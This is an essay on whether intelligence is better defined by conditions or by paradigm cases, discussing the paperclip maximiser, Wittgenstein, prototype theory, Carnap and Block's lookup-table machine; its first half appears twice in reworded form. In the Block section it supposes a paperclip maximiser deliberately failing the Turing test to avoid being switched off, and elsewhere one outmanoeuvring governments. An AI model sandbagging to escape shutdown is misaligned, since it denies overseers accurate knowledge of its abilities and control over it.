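# Defining intelligence by examples or by conditions: the argument among philosophers and AI safety writers

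## Defining a word by its conditions and defining it by examples

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Nobody has found a more exact definition that everyone accepts. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2018 survey that found hundreds of proposed definitions. People try to make the definition more exact in two ways. Some state conditions, or a formula, that anything intelligent must satisfy. Others start from cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as an adult human, who is intelligent, and a pocket calculator, which is not, and judge everything else by comparison with them.

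The two methods can give opposite answers about whether an imagined machine is intelligent. Take the paperclip maximiser, an AI of great ability whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose that it does better science than any human, outmanoeuvres every government, and turns whatever it can reach into paperclips. One person calls it superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any human being, because it is better at achieving its goal than anyone has ever been at achieving theirs. Another replies that nothing so single-minded could be intelligent, since an intelligent being would sooner or later ask whether the paperclips were worth making. The two may still agree about the machine's design, its plans and what would happen to the people in its way. They may also agree to call it an optimiser, which is a process, whatever it is made of, that reliably brings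 about outcomes ranking high on some ordering, in this case the number of paperclips. Even then, they would disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

The two sides may disagree only about a word. They could end the dispute by writing "intelligent₁" for skill at reaching goals and "intelligent₂" for that skill together with the power to question the goals, then agreeing that the machine has the first and lacks the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), discussing a similar dispute, argues that this solution is too easy. Subscripts can make any dispute look verbal. If "human₁" meant a creature with primate ancestors and "human₂" meant a creature that God made separately, the argument between biologists and creationists would look like a choice of labels, even though they plainly disagree about where humans came from.

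A better test is whether the answer affects any other question, and in the paperclip case it might. If great intelligence brings the ability to question one's goals, a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous might also be intelligent enough to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is right, we can't count on the machine's intelligence to make it stop. Both views are about how machines would behave, and choosing a definition of "intelligence" can't make either of them true or false.

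### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is a feature that a thing must have to fall under a word, though having it may not be enough. A sufficient condition is enough by itself. In the stock example, being a man and being unmarried are each necessary for being a bachelor. Neither is sufficient alone, because some men are married and some unmarried people are women, but together they are sufficient. A single condition can also be both necessary and sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of being born within the sound of Bow Bells, which by tradition is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. It also uses the example of Nellie the elephant. If every elephant has a trunk, then Nellie's being an elephant is sufficient for her having a trunk, and her having a trunk is necessary for her being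 an elephant. In definitions, these two claims are equivalent.

People who call the paperclip maximiser superintelligent treat effectiveness in reaching goals as a sufficient condition, while those who disagree treat the ability to examine one's goals as a necessary one. They cannot both be right about the same concept, because the machine reaches its goals effectively but cannot examine them.

Philosophers had good reasons to hope that most words would work like "bachelor". One list of conditions would explain how people learn a word, how they decide whether it applies, and what it is true of. This hope supported a method called conceptual analysis, in which philosophers propose a definition and then look for imaginary counterexamples. The method has proved much better at refuting definitions than at finding them. Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund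 Gettier described counterexamples in 1963. In a similar case, a man reads the time off a stopped clock at the one moment when it happens to be right. He has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but he does not know the time. Philosophers have since written dozens of papers on the problem without agreeing on how to repair the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives no example of an uncontroversial analysis of a philosophically interesting word.

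### Words whose cases share no common feature

One explanation for this record is that no such definitions exist. Ludwig Wittgenstein made the case with the word "game", in a passage of his *Philosophical Investigations* that Shawver reprints in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. He told his readers to look at whether games have something in common rather than assume that they must. Patience involves no competition, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but very different kinds. Wittgenstein found only overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances because relatives can share a build, a gait or an eye colour without any one trait being common to them all. He allowed that anyone can draw a boundary "for a special purpose", but held that a word is usable without one, just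 as people could measure length in paces before anyone fixed the pace at 75 centimetres.

In *Family Resemblances* (1975), the psychologists Rosch and Mervis asked 400 students to list the attributes of items from six everyday categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing). Each category had twenty items, and the students had a minute and a half for each item. In four categories, exactly one attribute applied to all twenty items, and in the other two, none did. Even the shared attribute was often useless as a definition. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit, but also of bread.

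Rosch and Mervis then scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and added up the scores of each item's attributes. An item with a high total has a lot in common with the other items in the category. Ranking the items by total closely matched an earlier ranking by how good an example of the category people thought each one was, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match.

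In the same study, the five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included skates and an elevator, had two. People who heard about the results still insisted that every category must have many common features, even when they could not name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that this is because people think first of the best examples, which do have a lot in common. Someone who defines intelligence while thinking only of clever adults could likewise mistake what those adults share for what all intelligent things share.

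This work led to prototype theory. A prototype is the typical or ideal member of a category, and other things fit the category better the more they resemble it. In Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes*, a thing belongs to the category if its match to the prototype passes some threshold, and things near the threshold are borderline. Borderline cases are easy to find. For McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged 540 pairs of words twice. They agreed with one another, and with their earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about whether bookends are furniture, and many changed their answers between sessions. Hampton puts the rate of changed answers for such items as high as 25 per cent.

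Letting people answer "possibly" doesn't help much either. In an experiment by Hampton and a student, people who had that third option were 84 per cent consistent about what was "definitely" in a category, compared with 83 per cent for people who could only answer yes or no. Within a week, more than one answer in twenty switched between "definitely yes" and "definitely no". Hampton and two colleagues also tried giving people a purpose, such as sorting goods fairly for import tax, but they wavered just as much. Wittgenstein was right that a purpose can justify a boundary, but somebody still has to decide where the boundary goes.

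A word with typical and untypical cases can still have a definition. People will rate odd numbers by how good an example each one is, even though "odd number" has an exact definition. So even if psychologists find that people have a clear picture of an intelligent person, intelligence may still have a clear definition.

### Three uses of a paradigm case

A paradigm case is an example that nearly everyone agrees falls under a word, and that people use to teach, anchor or test the word's meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* describes it as something about which one wants to say "That's an X if anything is". An adult human is a paradigm case of an intelligent being, but people who appeal to this example may have quite different procedures in mind for deciding whether anything else is intelligent.

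Prototype theory suggests that something counts as intelligent if it is enough like an adult human. The paperclip maximiser makes plans and does science, as an adult human does, but it differs in having a single fixed aim. Whether it is similar enough depends on how much weight each feature gets, and the example of an adult human doesn't determine those weights. People would probably disagree about whether the maximiser is intelligent, as they do about whether bookends are furniture.

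The word "gold" works differently. Pyrite looks like gold but isn't, because gold is an element with 79 protons in each nucleus and pyrite is a compound of iron and sulphur. People used the word for thousands of years without knowing this. They had samples of gold, and anything else with the same hidden nature was also gold. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam built a theory of meaning around cases like this, in which a word can refer to a kind of stuff without relying on any description in the speaker's mind. Ordinary people seem to reason the same way about animals and illness. Most, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, flu comes with a virus and a runny nose, and everyone knows that the virus causes the runny nose.

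If the adult human is a sample in this sense, a machine that talks exactly like a person could lack intelligence, and something that looks nothing like a person could have it. One would have to examine their inner workings to find out. This procedure also assumes that the sample has a single underlying nature. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, and it is disputed whether human intelligence is one thing or several.

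Examples can also be used to test a definition that comes from somewhere else, much as the stopped clock is used to test a definition of knowledge. Wang uses examples this way. Wang holds that a definition of intelligence must cover an average human. A definition that covers everything is useless, though, and most people would not call an ordinary program for sorting or arithmetic intelligent. Wang adds that the definition must not require anything specific to human biology or history, because "intelligence" would then mean the same thing as "human intelligence".

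Seven cases are enough to separate the main rival definitions:

- An adult human, whom every serious definition has to include.
- A pocket calculator, which beats any person at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Nearly everyone leaves it out.
- A lookup table, an imagined machine that answers by retrieving stored replies to every possible conversation, without working anything out.
- A gold-making wand, an imagined magic wand that produces gold and does no thinking.
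- Natural selection, which has produced eyes and wings with no foresight at all.
- A paperclip maximiser.
- A current language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and then answers questions and writes essays or computer code on request.

### The paradigm case argument

In the middle of the twentieth century, some philosophers thought that examples could even prove that things exist. Norman Malcolm argued in 1942 that nobody could understand words like "after" or "to the left of" without having met real instances, so anyone who understood them well enough to deny the reality of space and time had to be wrong. Antony Flew applied this argument to free will. He argued that men sometimes marry the women they want to marry, under no threat or pressure, and that such marriages are paradigm cases of acting freely, so people sometimes act freely.

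Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, replied that this reasoning would prove that miracles exist, since "miracle" is a meaningful word too. He also posed a dilemma. If "free" means "like what that bridegroom did", then calling the bridegroom free is a tautology, which refutes nobody. If the bridegroom is only an illustration of freedom, he could be a bad one, since a psychiatrist may find that he acted from compulsion, and the debate continues.

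The dilemma seems to me too hard to escape for the argument to prove what Flew wanted, but something more modest survives it.

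## Defining a word by its conditions and defining it by examples

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Nobody has found a more exact definition that everyone accepts. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2018 survey that found hundreds of proposed definitions. People try to define the word more exactly in two ways. Some state conditions, or a formula, that anything intelligent must satisfy. Others start from cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as an adult human, who is intelligent, and a pocket calculator, which is not, and judge everything else by comparison with them.

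The two methods can give opposite answers about the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI of great ability whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose that it does better science than any human, outmanoeuvres every government, and turns whatever it can reach into paperclips. One person calls it superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any human, because it achieves its goal better than anyone ever has. Another replies that nothing so single-minded could be intelligent, since an intelligent being would eventually ask whether the paperclips were worth making. The two may agree about the machine's design, its plans and what would happen to the people in its way. They may also agree to call it an optimiser, a process that, whatever it is made of, reliably brings about outcomes that rank high on some ordering, in this case the number of paperclips. If they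 agree on all this, what do they still disagree about?

The two sides may disagree only about a word. They could use "intelligent₁" for skill at reaching goals and "intelligent₂" for that skill together with the power to question the goals, then agree that the machine is intelligent₁ but not intelligent₂. But this solution is too easy, according to a discussion of a similar dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), because subscripts can make any dispute look verbal. If "human₁" meant humans as evolutionary biologists understand them and "human₂" meant humans as creationists do, the argument between the two camps would look like a choice of labels, though it plainly is not.

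A better test is whether the answer affects any other question, and in the paperclip case it might. If great intelligence comes with the ability to question one's goals, a machine clever enough to be dangerous might also be clever enough to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a machine's intelligence alone gives no reason to expect it to stop. Both views are claims about how machines would behave, and whether they are true doesn't depend on how we define intelligence.

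### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is a feature that a thing must have for a word to apply to it, though having it may not be enough. A sufficient condition is enough by itself. In the stock example, being a man and being unmarried are each necessary for being a bachelor. Neither is sufficient alone, because some men are married and some unmarried people are women, but together they are sufficient. A single condition can also be both necessary and sufficient. By tradition, everyone born within the sound of Bow Bells is a Cockney, and nobody else is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives that example and another about elephants. If every elephant has a trunk, then being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. In matters of definition, these two statements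 are equivalent.

The dispute over whether the paperclip maximiser is superintelligent is about which conditions are necessary or sufficient. Those who call the machine superintelligent treat effectiveness in reaching goals as sufficient, while those who refuse treat the ability to examine one's goals as necessary. The machine is effective but lacks that ability, so the two sides cannot both be right about the same concept.

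Philosophers had good reasons to hope that most words would work like "bachelor". One list of conditions would explain how people learn a word, how they decide whether it applies, and what it is true of. Their method, conceptual analysis, was to propose a definition and then look for an imaginary counterexample. It has proved much better at refuting definitions than at finding them. Philosophers traditionally took knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier challenged the definition in 1963. A man who reads the time off a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief and a decent reason for it, yet he does not know the time. Philosophers have since written dozens of papers on the problem without agreeing on how to repair the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are few successful definitions of this kind, and none is beyond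 controversy.

### Words whose cases share no common feature

One explanation for this record is that no such definitions exist. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued this using the word "game", in a passage of his *Philosophical Investigations* that Shawver reprints in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. He told readers to look at whether games have something in common rather than assume that they must. Patience involves no competition between players, and a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but hardly the same skill. Wittgenstein concluded that games are connected by overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances because relatives can share a build, a gait or an eye colour without all of them having any one trait in common. He allowed that anyone can draw a boundary "for a special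 purpose", but held that the word is usable without one, just as people could use the pace as a measure of length before anyone fixed it at 75 centimetres.

In *Family Resemblances*, the psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975) looked for attributes shared by all members of everyday categories. They took twenty items from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Four of the categories had exactly one attribute common to all twenty items, and the other two had none. Even the shared attribute was often useless as a definition. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit, but also of bread.

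Rosch and Mervis then scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and added up the scores of each item's attributes. An item with a high total has a lot in common with the other items in the category. Ranking the items by their totals gave nearly the same order as an earlier ranking, based on how good an example of the category people thought each item was. The correlations ran from 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match.

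In the same study, the five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, among them skates and an elevator, had two. People who heard about the results still insisted that every category must have many common features, even when they could not name one that had no counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that this is because people think first of the best examples, which do have a lot in common. Someone who defines intelligence while thinking only of clever adults could likewise mistake features those adults share for features of all intelligence.

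This work led to prototype theory. A prototype is the typical or ideal member of a category, and other things fit the category better the more they resemble it. According to Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes*, a thing belongs to the category if its match to the prototype passes some threshold, and things near the threshold are borderline. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged 540 pairs of words twice. They agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items like bookends, and often changed their answers between sessions. According to Hampton, people changed their answers on such items up to 25 per cent of the time.

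Letting people answer "possibly" doesn't help much either. In an experiment that Hampton ran with a student, people given that third option were 84 per cent consistent about what was "definitely" in a category, about the same as the 83 per cent for people who answered only yes or no. More than one in twenty answers changed from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", or the reverse, within a week. Hampton and two colleagues also tried giving people a purpose, such as sorting goods fairly for import tax, but their answers were no more consistent. Wittgenstein was right that a purpose can justify a boundary, but someone still has to decide where to draw it.

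A word can have typical and untypical cases and still have a definition. People rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though "odd number" has an exact definition. So even if psychologists find that people have a clear picture of an intelligent person, "intelligent" could still have a clear definition.

### Three uses of a paradigm case

A paradigm case is an example that nearly everyone agrees falls under a word, and that people use to teach, fix or test the word's meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* describes it as the sort of thing about which one wants to say "That's an X if anything is". An adult human is a paradigm case of an intelligent being. People who agree on this may still have quite different procedures in mind for using the example to judge other cases.

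Prototype theory suggests that something counts as intelligent if it is enough like an adult human. The paperclip maximiser resembles an adult human in making plans and doing science, but differs in having a single fixed aim. Whether it is similar enough depends on how much weight each feature gets, which the example of an adult human doesn't determine. People would probably disagree about whether the maximiser is intelligent, as they do about whether bookends are furniture.

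The word "gold" works differently. Pyrite glitters like gold, but it is a compound of iron and sulphur, while gold is an element with 79 protons in each nucleus. People used the word for thousands of years without knowing this. They had samples, and anything with the same hidden nature as the samples was also gold. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam built theories of meaning around cases like this, on which a word can refer to a kind of stuff without relying on a description in the speaker's head. Ordinary people seem to reason in the same way about animals. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, will say that it is still a dog. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* gives a similar example about illness, in which people know that the flu virus causes the runny nose and not the other way round.

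If the adult human is a sample in this sense, a machine that talks exactly like a person could lack intelligence, just as fool's gold is not gold, and something that looks nothing like a person could be intelligent. One would have to examine their internal workings to find out. The procedure also assumes that the sample has a single underlying nature. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, and it is disputed whether human intelligence is one thing or several.

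Examples can also test a definition that comes from somewhere else, as the stopped-clock example tests a definition of knowledge. Wang, for instance, rejects any definition of intelligence that fails to cover an average human. Wang also rejects one so broad that it covers everything, and notes that most people would not call an ordinary sorting or arithmetic program intelligent. Wang adds that the definition must not require anything peculiar to human biology or history, or "intelligence" and "human intelligence" would be the same concept.

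Seven cases are enough to separate the main rival definitions:

- An adult human, whom every serious definition has to include.
- A pocket calculator, which beats any person at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Nearly everyone leaves it out.
- A lookup table, an imagined machine that answers by retrieving stored replies to every possible conversation, without working anything out.
- A gold-making wand, an imagined magic wand that produces gold and does no thinking.
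- Natural selection, which has produced eyes and wings with no foresight at all.
- A paperclip maximiser, with its great ability and its one goal.
- A current language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and then answers questions and writes essays or computer code on request.

### The paradigm case argument

In the middle of the twentieth century, some philosophers thought that examples could also prove that things exist. Norman Malcolm argued in 1942 that nobody could understand words like "after" or "to the left of" without having met real instances, so anyone who understood them well enough to deny that space and time are real had to be wrong. Antony Flew applied the idea to free will. He argued that men sometimes marry the women they want to marry, under no threat or pressure, and that because such marriages are paradigm cases of acting freely, people sometimes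 act freely.

Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, replied that this reasoning would also prove the existence of miracles, since "miracle" is a meaningful word too. He also argued that if "free" means "like what that bridegroom did", calling the bridegroom free is a tautology and so refutes nobody. If the bridegroom is instead an example of freedom, he could turn out to be a bad one, since his psychiatrist may find a compulsion, and the debate remains unsettled.

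The paradigm-case argument still has a more modest use. A sceptic's claim often stays plausible only because the sceptic shifts, unnoticed, between the usual sense of a word and a special one, and the encyclopedia article *Paradigm-Case Argument* credits the argument with exposing such shifts. Anyone who claimed that no human being had ever been intelligent would have to explain what they meant by "intelligent". But the argument doesn't settle new cases such as paperclip maximisers, because Flew's reasoning needs a case that is already a paradigm, and nobody learned the word "intelligent" from those machines. An example also doesn't show which of its features made it an example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Adult humans pursue goals, question them, get bored and have livers. Having a liver presumably doesn't matter to being intelligent, but pointing at a human isn't enough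 to establish that questioning goals does.

### Explication

Rudolf Carnap, a logician and philosopher of science, thought that much of this effort went into the wrong task. He proposed replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one made for a purpose, instead of asking what the everyday concept really means. He called this explication, the old concept the explicandum, and the new one the explicatum. The work starts with examples and informal remarks that pin down which use of the word is at issue. Alfred Tarski's explication of "true", for instance, covers the word as applied to sentences, not as used in "true friend". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap then judged a proposed explicatum by four criteria, all matters of degree.

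The first criterion is similarity to the old concept: people should be able to use the new concept in most of the places where they used the old one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and simple, but it fails because it has nothing to do with intelligence. Yet Carnap allowed considerable differences between the old and new concepts, so a good enough theory can justify rejecting some of the old examples. Zoologists, for instance, stopped counting whales as fish because a concept that excluded them was more useful to biology.

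An exact concept has clear rules of use that connect it with other concepts in science, as "25 degrees centigrade" does and "warm" does not. Wang points out that defining intelligence in terms of "thinking" or "consciousness" doesn't make it more exact unless those words are defined too. A fruitful concept helps people state general laws or, for Wang's purposes, helps an engineer decide what to build. Simplicity matters least, and mainly when definitions are otherwise equally good. The criteria can conflict, and Wang concedes that researchers weigh them subjectively.

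Carnap's own work on confirmation shows what the method can achieve. Scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, and they may mean either of two things:

- H is probable given the evidence: P(H | E) is above some threshold, say 0.9.
- The evidence has made H more probable than it was: P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

A medical test that raises the chance of a rare disease from one in a thousand to one in twenty confirms the disease in the sense of raising its probability, but not in the sense of making it probable. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced the absurdity to the assumptions, some of which hold for one sense and some for the other. Splitting the word in two solved a real problem. Adding subscripts achieves little when it only ends a conversation,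 but "intelligent₁" and "intelligent₂" might be useful if each led to predictions that people could not make with a single word.

On this approach, there is no single correct explicatum of intelligence, but some serve a given purpose better than others. Someone who wants to predict which machines could overpower their makers may do best with a concept that covers the paperclip maximiser despite its lack of reflection. Someone deciding whose advice to take about how to live would want a different concept.

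The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a problem that disappears under a more exact treatment was never a real one. That may well be true of some disputes over intelligence, but Strawson's objection still applies to anyone who establishes a result about the new concept and then states it using the old word. For example, a proof that skill at reaching goals can be combined with any goal would not, without further argument, show that a being who is intelligent in the everyday sense could care only about paperclips.

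## Turing's test, the lookup table and the typical intelligent person, 1950 to 1985

The mathematician Alan Turing replaced a vague question, much as Carnap replaced vague concepts. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began by asking "Can machines think?" but declined to define "machine" or "think". He wrote that looking for the answer in the ordinary use of those words would lead to a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He instead proposed the closely related question of whether a machine could pass for a human being in conversation.

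In the usual version of the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine in one room and a person in another. After a fixed time, perhaps an hour, the judge must say which is which, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell. Typing prevents the machine's looks and voice from influencing the judge. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, traces the idea to the closing paragraphs of Turing's earlier "Intelligent Machinery", which describe a form of the test restricted to chess players.

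Turing saw that the test is harder on machines than on people. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might likewise do something that deserved to be called thinking and still not sound human. Turing considered this objection very strong, and answered only that nobody needs to worry about it if some machine does pass. So he did not treat passing as a necessary condition of thinking.

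It is harder to say whether Turing thought that passing was sufficient. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether it thinks, but was near enough for the purpose. That sounds more like a claim about good evidence than a definition. Many readers still took the test as a definition. The philosopher Ned Block, for example, describes it as an especially influential behaviourist definition of intelligence, meaning one that mentions only what a thing does or would do, not what goes on inside it.

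Such a definition easily classifies most of the seven cases, but the lookup table is difficult. An adult human and a current language model can hold the conversation, while a pocket calculator, a gold-making wand and natural selection cannot.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block tried to put the definition in its strongest form before attacking it. An obvious weakness was its reliance on human judges, since it would be strange if a machine's intelligence depended on how gullible its judges were. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed a sentence about their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. If it found no key word, it could return to something the person had said earlier, or ask who the psychiatrist was.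 Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges can also wrongly reject a machine that thinks well but has a machine-like style.

Block therefore removed the judge and supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could say exactly what makes a reply sensible without mentioning intelligence. He also replaced the tendency to give sensible replies with the capacity to give them, because a paralysed person may be intelligent but say nothing, and a machine might believe that acting intelligently was against its interests. A paperclip maximiser that expected people to switch off any clever machine would have a good reason to fail the test on purpose, but it would still have the capacity to pass.

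Under the resulting definition, a thing has intelligence, or at least the conversational kind, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

Block then described a machine that meets the definition:

1. Consider every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are a great many, but the number is finite, because only so many combinations of letters will fit into an hour's typing.
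2. A very large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers imagine a particular person giving them. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions.
3. The programmers record all these strings on tape.
4. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
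5. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is over.

If the programmers have done their job, the machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge can type, but it only matches strings and copies out the next sentence. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it beforehand for exactly that conversation.

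Block rejects the objection that any programmed machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. He argues that people who build an intelligent machine will presumably give it general ways of learning and solving problems, and that it will then produce answers none of them thought of. Those answers will be the machine's own, just as a child's ideas belong to the child however hard the parents worked on its education.

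If Block is right about the machine, no amount of sensible conversation, actual or possible, is sufficient for intelligence, because intelligence also depends on the internal process that produces it. Block calls this view psychologism. It does not require a mind to work like ours. If we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, and then learned that their minds worked quite differently from ours, Block thinks it would be chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent. His argument rules out only the machine's way of producing replies.

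The argument extends beyond conversation. Block points out that an intelligent being could have eyes that worked like a film camera, passing on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such pictures, and so only finitely many sequences of them in a given time. In principle, programmers could list every sequence and store a suitable movement for each one. A robot using this list would behave as intelligently as a person in every situation, but would have no more going on inside it than the machine with the tapes.

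### The size of the table, and whether it matters

A simplified version shows how big such a machine would be. Suppose that the keyboard has 100 characters and the whole conversation is 1,000 characters long, which is less than a page of typing. There are 100 possibilities for each position, so the number of possible strings is

100¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10²)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10¹⁹²⁰ strings. If each atom stored only one string, the table could cover conversations of at most 40 characters, because 100⁴⁰ is 10⁸⁰. That is about the length of a short exchange such as "Did you sleep well?" and "Yes, thank you."

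Most of these strings are gibberish, and the programmers would throw them away. Block considers an estimate that leaves them out. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues put the number of grammatical English sentences of 20 words at about 10³⁰. If 10¹⁵ of those make sense, and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. Programmers could save space by arranging the conversations as a tree and storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Then only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, and on the same assumptions the tree has 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, still far too many to store.

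Block's main answer to the objection that nobody could build the machine is that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind. He adds that the machine may be physically possible. Physicists have repeatedly found that supposedly elementary particles have parts, and if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a volume the size of a human head. Even if the machine would break the laws of physics, it need not break any law of human psychology, so the definition could not be a psychological law either.

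Block also suggests making the task easier. The judge could keep to Basic English, which has only 850 words. People get bored, misread sentences, and talk about themselves instead of answering, so a machine could match most of them with a smaller tree and some of Weizenbaum's tricks. Block admits that these changes only postpone the explosion in the number of strings, but he hopes they might postpone it for long enough.

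The main answer is the strongest. It works against anyone who says that "intelligent" means "able to converse sensibly", but less well against someone who follows Carnap and offers the definition as a useful replacement for a vague idea, since a replacement doesn't have to classify correctly things that cannot exist. Block anticipates this reply and says it would carry some weight if its supporters had given any reason to think the definition would help psychologists build better theories, but that they had given none.

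Block's lookup-table machine also does little to weaken the modest reading of Turing, on which passing the test is good evidence of thought. If a lookup table of the necessary size cannot physically exist, anything that keeps up a long and unpredictable conversation must be doing it in some other way. Block sets this physical impossibility aside, but it is a large part of why the test is informative.

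Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had written that intelligence exists to keep the number of possibilities to be searched from exploding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition be revised to count a thing as intelligent if it can reply sensibly without setting off such an explosion. Block accepts that this is an improvement, but points out that it gives up behaviourism because it adds a condition about what happens inside the machine. He also finds it ambiguous. If a machine only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of the lookup table may qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans may not qualify, since human thought may also rely on methods that would break down on longer problems.

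Others object that the programmers have to know the length of the test in advance, so a test of random or unlimited length would expose the machine. Block replies that people have a limit too, since nobody lives long enough to pass a test that lasts five hundred years. One could answer that people would go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never grew tired or bored, while the table would still run out of tape. Block happily agrees, because this answer depends on a theory about the separate parts of the human mind, which a behaviourist is not entitled to use.

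### What if someone disagrees about the machine?

Block describes how the lookup table works and expects his readers to agree that it lacks intelligence, but he doesn't prove it. He says the table lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, suggests that this richness may involve general principles of learning and problem-solving, and wishes he could say more. He thinks one clear counterexample is enough to reject a definition, even without a better one to offer, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive.

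Block uses the table as a counterexample to this definition, as other philosophers use the stopped clock against the old definition of knowledge. A critic could say that Block has only given "intelligent" a new meaning, since we ordinarily judge intelligence by what people say and do. Block replies with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other, a trick he learned from a comic book. Once we know this, we stop treating his play as evidence of intelligence, without feeling that we have changed the meaning of the word. Block also appeals to Putnam's view of words like "gold". On that view, the table would resemble an intelligent thing without being one, as fool's gold resembles gold.

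Block says in a note that the table is unintelligent because its processing is simple, although the story suggests it is because the table echoes other people's intelligence. A table that came into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would have equally simple processing and be just as unintelligent.

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but rejects his explanation. He locates the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone with romantic poetry that a friend is whispering to him. The comparison fits the machine with programmers very well, but it fits the accidental one less well, because nobody supplied its words. Although the two philosophers agree about the case, Block uses it to argue against behaviourism and Ben-Yami to defend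 it.

People may also disagree about the case itself. Block then imagines a computer that predicts the movement of every particle in your body and uses the results to control a robot, which would say whatever you would say. He thinks the machine would not be intelligent, because it would be calculating the paths of particles and not doing philosophy, but he says this is only arguable. Many people would disagree, since the calculation would reproduce everything your brain does. Block warns in a note that intuitions about such machines are easy to manipulate. The philosopher William Lycan had pointed out that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a human brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that anyone was having an experience. An argument from a clear case becomes weaker as the case becomes less clear, which is one reason people who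 revived the lookup table in 2026 to argue about language models could not simply repeat Block's verdict.

### Asking people what an intelligent person is like

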